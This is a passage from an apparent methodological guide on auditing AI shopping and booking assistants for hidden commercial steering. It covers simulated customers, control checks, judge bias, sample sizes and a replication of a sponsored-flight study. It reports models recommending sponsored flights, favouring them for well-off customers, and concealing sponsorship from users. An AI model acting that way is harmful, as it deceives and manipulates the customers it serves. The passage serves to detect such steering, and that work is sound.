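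Simulated customers can be more receptive to a sales pitch than real ones, a bias that matters more to a shop. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a simulated customer wrote the next message in place of the real one. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. An auditor who tested the laptop assistant on simulated customers would probably overstate how well a hard sell works.

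Chen also reports that the error was concentrated on the non-buyers. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut the average error to about a fifth, but it shifted error onto the buyers, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect simulator could produce one. Suppose that at some point half of the customers say they are interested and later buy, while the other half say they are busy and don't. A perfect simulator can't predict which customers will buy, so it would write each reply half of the time for both groups. Its replies would then seem too keen for the non-buyers and too reluctant for the buyers, which is roughly the pattern that remained after Chen changed the prompt.

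Simulated users can also match people's average change in opinion while getting individuals wrong. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read online comments about three topics, including basic income, and matched each person with a simulated copy. When the copies started from the person's real opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent error in one direction. But the comments changed people's opinions little overall, so a copy that repeated its starting opinion would also have come close on average. The copies' opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The simulations failed when the models had to generate the starting opinion from a person's age, personality and similar details.

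### Beliefs that respond to the wrong things

Moore and colleagues built a simulated user that keeps an explicit record of what it believes. For the claim that social media make people stupid, the record might include the belief that short videos reduce attention spans, with a probability attached. The program splits each persuasive message into separate points, adjusts the probabilities of the relevant beliefs, and has a language model write the reply. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how human the conversations and changes of belief looked. Real people scored 80, the simulator 81, and an ordinary language model playing the user 65.

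The researchers also tested a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Repetition moved the ordinary simulated users more than GPT-5's arguments did. It ranked second of six persuaders with those users and last with the new simulator, so an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant by changing the simulator. People probably resist bare repetition better than the ordinary simulated users did, but the study has no human result to compare because its participants talked only to GPT-5. The new simulator was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the final beliefs of particular people.

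The kind of argument also matters. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online debates in which people had said which replies changed their view. Language models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than those people did. Simulated shoppers might therefore respond more than real ones to "experts recommend A" and less to a story about a ruined holiday.

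*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that a more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. The right simulator may also depend on which customers it simulates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

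### When the simulated shopper changes between arms

Randomisation works because it gives each arm similar people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users can lose this advantage. Suppose two simulated shoppers are both described as a 35-year-old accountant who needs a laptop, and the instructed assistant talks to one of them about weight and travel. A language model fills in missing details from the conversation so far, so this shopper may become a frequent traveller while the other doesn't. A real shopper's travel habits don't depend on which assistant she gets, but a simulated shopper's can, and the auditor would then be comparing two different people.

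To check for this, the auditor can ask about something the assistant cannot have changed, known as a negative control outcome. One example is how often the shopper travelled last year. Lin and colleagues measure the difference between arms with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in how many shoppers gave each answer:

TVD = ½ Σ | P(answer in arm 1) − P(answer in arm 2) |.

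If 60% of the shoppers in one arm and 40% in the other say they travelled most weeks, and the rest say they didn't, the distance is ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The distance should be close to zero, apart from random variation.

The remedy is to write the travel habits into both shoppers' descriptions before the conversation starts, using the answers both arms gave. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the bias when the added details were relevant to both the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

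Simulated shoppers are still useful for finding faults in a trial's design and for choosing which versions of the assistant to test on people. Before relying on them for more, an auditor could put them through a trial whose human result is known. In the book experiment, for example, they would have to choose sponsored books about 61% of the time with the persuading chatbot and 27% with the neutral one to match people. Unpublished results make the test fairer, because published ones may be in the model's training data.

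## Testing the result for noise and false alarms

Suppose the +18 points for the laptops come from a single run of 100 conversations with the seller's instruction and 100 without it. A second run would give a different figure, and an auditor who calculates enough figures will find a large one by chance. The checks work best in a fixed order, because the early ones measure the noise that the later ones must account for.

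### Run the reference against itself

The auditor first compares two batches from the unmodified assistant, using the same software, judge and calculations as in the main comparison. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference comes from chance or a fault. If the assistant recommends A half the time, two batches of 100 will differ by at least 10 recommendations about 18% of the time and by at least 18 about 1% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the +18-point difference, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 31 points.

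Kaplan ran this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of shortcuts that make models cheaper to run. A judge rated replies from 1 to 7, and two runs of the unmodified model on 220 prompts differed by −0.05 points, with an interval of −0.18 to +0.08. The check fails if the interval excludes zero, which will happen by chance one time in 20, so the auditor should repeat a failed check before searching for a fault.

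Kaplan also produced replies by a more complicated method that should, mathematically, give the same distribution as the unmodified model. During development, this check exposed two software bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. The laptop auditor could run a similar check by sending the unmodified prompt through the code that normally inserts the seller's instruction, with nothing to insert.

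A broken measurement that always gives zero would pass both tests, so the auditor also needs a positive control, a case with a known effect. An assistant instructed to recommend A every time should score close to 100%. If it scores 5%, either the instruction isn't reaching the model or the judge isn't working.

### Why identical systems appear to diverge

Over many runs, the signed shift between identical systems averages zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. A divergence is never negative, so its errors can't cancel. Here are two equally likely results from batches of 100:

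| A in first batch | A in second batch | Signed shift | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 47 | +6 points | 0.007 |
| 47 | 53 | −6 points | 0.007 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.007 |

On average, two identical systems show a divergence of roughly (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of outcomes and n is the number of conversations in each batch. Each batch contributes half of this. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives an error of the same size for entropy, a related measure. With batches of 100, the average divergence is 0.01 for two laptops and 0.04 for five, and the latter is more than half of the 0.066 that the seller's instruction produced.

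The approximation works only when every outcome is fairly common. If one batch contains an outcome that the reference batch lacks, the estimated divergence is infinite. This can happen with any finite sample, so the expected value of the estimate is always infinite, as *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) explains. Total variation distance is always finite, but its estimate is also biased upward. If two batches of 100 are drawn from the same distribution, split about evenly between A and B, the average distance between them is about 0.056.

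To allow for the bias, the auditor can pool the 200 recommendations, split them at random into two groups of 100, and recalculate the divergence, repeating this several thousand times. About 1.5% of these shuffles give 0.066 or more, which is rare enough for the result to pass. An auditor with access to both models' probabilities can avoid the bias by averaging ln(q/p) over sampled replies, according to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022).

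### How many conversations to run

The number depends on the smallest shift that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a rate of 25% from one of 20% takes 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 conversations per arm. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560, because measured rates vary more near 50%. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many conversations.

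With only 100 conversations per arm, an auditor would detect the difference between 25% and 20% about 13% of the time. The measured difference would have to be nearly 12 points to be significant, so any significant result would be more than twice the true difference. This is why small studies that find steering tend to exaggerate it. Even a true difference of 18 points would not be significant in about a quarter of studies this size.

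A small study that finds no difference doesn't show that an assistant is neutral either. Kaplan declares two systems equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within a range chosen beforehand. To show that an instruction changes recommendations by less than 5 points either way, the shop needs about 1,700 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of success, assuming the instruction has no effect and the rates are near 50%.

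### Models that change during the test

Suppose the auditor runs the instructed assistant on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the auditor runs the reference on Friday. If the update adds 10 points to every rate for A, the measured shift will be +8 instead of +18.

Such updates are common enough to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models to other software. Using a shuffle test to compare each endpoint's next-token probabilities over time, they found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but many services don't return the probabilities it needs.

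The remedy is to run both arms' conversations in random order over the same hours. An update then affects both arms, and cancels out of the difference if it affects them equally. The auditor should also compare the reference's early conversations with its later ones. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the model probably changed, and the measured shift is an average over two versions of the assistant. *MOSS* (2026) points out that a hosted judge can also change without notice, so the judge should score replies from both arms in one mixed batch.

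### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of recommendations of A but also wrongly reports a recommendation of A in 10% of the other replies. True rates of 68% and 50% are then measured as 64.4% and 50%, and the shift shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. If the error rates are the same in both arms, the auditor can recover the true shift by dividing the measured shift by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

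Judge errors that differ between the arms are more dangerous. The seller's instruction might make replies sound warmer about A without changing how often they recommend it, so that the judge wrongly reports a recommendation in 30% of the replies that don't make one, compared with 10% in the reference arm. If the true rate is 50% in both arms, the judge will report 60% and 50%, a shift of 10 points that doesn't exist. Running the reference against itself can't reveal this, because that comparison averages zero however biased the judge is. People need to label a random sample of replies from both arms, without knowing which arm each came from. The judge fails the check if its error rates, measured against those labels, differ between the arms.

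Adding more judges is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

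A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.39, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Better models don't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The 0.98 correlation between the two judges that Pradhan and colleagues used may also partly reflect shared errors.

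Who supplies the labels also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. An auditor who wants to know whether shoppers would take a reply as a recommendation of A should have shoppers label the replies.

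Human raters don't fully agree with one another, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels, and the raters agreed with one another on 88.9%. A judge this close to human agreement is good enough for many purposes, if it does equally well in both arms.

### Resampling whole conversations

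Replies to the same request tend to be similar, as do turns within a conversation, so the formula for judges applies here. If an auditor collects 20 replies to each of 50 requests, and replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 replies provide about as much information about the average rate as 150 independent ones. Collecting more replies to those 50 requests could never raise this above 167, so the auditor would learn more by adding new requests.

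The usual way to get a reliable interval is the clustered bootstrap. The auditor draws 50 requests at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and includes all of each request's conversations from both arms. The auditor then calculates the shift, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. When each request has only one conversation and the auditor is studying its turns, the auditor draws whole conversations. Li and colleagues did this when they edited assistants' messages one at a time. They also had to decide how to weight conversations of different lengths, because the average effect of an edit was 0.148 when every conversation counted equally and 0.110 when every edit did.

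A result fails this check if its interval excludes zero only when the auditor treats every reply as independent. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of replies. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant only under the first method.

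The right unit also depends on whether the claim is about the models tested or about models in general. For the ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested, the 46.9% rate of sponsored-flight recommendations has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the same rate is used as an estimate for all open-weight models, the margin is about 14 points, because the models differ so much and only ten were tested. Even that margin assumes that the ten are a representative sample.

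### Testing thirty turns

With 100 continuations at each turn, the chance of A has a standard error of up to 5 points, which is why a change between two turns has one of about 7. Suppose a conversation has thirty such changes and nobody steered it. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The largest change would typically be about 16 points. Neighbouring changes share an estimate, so the tests aren't quite independent, but this makes some false alarms easier to spot. If the estimate at one turn is too high by chance, the path will rise there and fall back at the next turn.

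The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The 21-point jump after the question about travel has a p-value of about 0.002, which is well below the threshold of 0.0083 for the six changes in that conversation but just above the threshold of 0.0017 for thirty tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. For thirty tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The auditor can also use one set of continuations to choose a turn and a fresh set to test it, which leaves only one test.

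Every extra outcome, judge or wording adds more tests. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which uses Holm's method, labels each test as planned before the run or added after the researchers saw results. An audit should label its tests the same way.

### Trying to reproduce a published rate

The 46.9% comes from an attempt to reproduce *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from the paper's description and ran it on their ten open-weight models and on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

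Their first version contained three faults, none of which produced an error message. First, they had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons before answering used them all and returned nothing. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when they expected about 65%. Second, some models' answers arrived in a different data field, so the software stored them as blank. Third, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, which mentioned sponsors, and counted those mentions as disclosure to the user. Measured concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. A positive control would probably have caught all three faults.

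After these repairs, the general pattern held up. Many models still recommended the sponsored flight often, and all ten open-weight models did so more often for customers who seemed well off, as models had on average in the original. The exact rates are harder to compare. Maier and colleagues inferred the original ones from the intercepts of an equation that Wu and colleagues had fitted, which they read as log-odds. But all the printed intercepts lie between 0 and 1. Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning has an intercept of 0.00, which as log-odds would mean a 50% chance, yet it never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers in the main experiment. The intercepts look more like probabilities, which would make the gaps larger:

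| | Replication | Original, reading intercepts as log-odds | Original, reading them as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 71% | 89% |

The same problem affects the replication's closest match, where the fitted intercept for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 0.81, compared with 0.86 in the original. The 0.81 is a log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. If the original's 0.86 is a probability, the two results are 17 percentage points apart.

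Another result clearly failed to replicate. When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsored one in 11 of 100 replies, compared with 73% to 86% in the original. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Maier and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's recommendation rate was lower because OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. That is plausible, but differences in procedure could also be responsible. The replication divided its 100 runs per model among 12 combinations of customer, reasoning style and prompt wording. About eight runs per combination are too few to show where the results diverged.

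The main rate for the same 1,000 replies varied by 24 points depending on the judge: 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. Rates from two studies with different judges could therefore differ widely even if the models had behaved identically.

Wording mattered more in the customer's message than in the sponsor's instruction. Wu and colleagues reworded the instruction twice and found no significant difference on average. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the customer's message that asked for a comparison table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which cut the rate to 1.0%. A different sentence with a similar rule and no table cut the rate to 2.4%, so the rule may account for most of the drop. Testing a request for the table alone would have shown whether it does.

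### A checklist for other people's claims

| Item | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The exact model, prompt or message used for comparison | A rate with nothing to compare it with |
| Estimand | Whose behaviour changed, and in which conversations | Recommendations presented as purchases |
| Scale | Named endpoints, and human labels from both arms | A single judge that nobody checked |
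| Placebo | The reference against itself, or a beneficiary nobody suspects | Tests of the suspected target only |
| Uncertainty | Intervals based on whole conversations or questions, and the number of tests | Every turn counted as independent |
| Second reference | The shift from another defensible baseline | A change of sign, or no second result |

The 46.9% figure fails the first item because every run included the sponsorship cue. The fall to 1.0% has much better support. In 465 of 1,000 matched pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only when the added sentence was absent, and in 6 pairs only when it was present. The rate with the sentence also stayed below 2% under all three judges.
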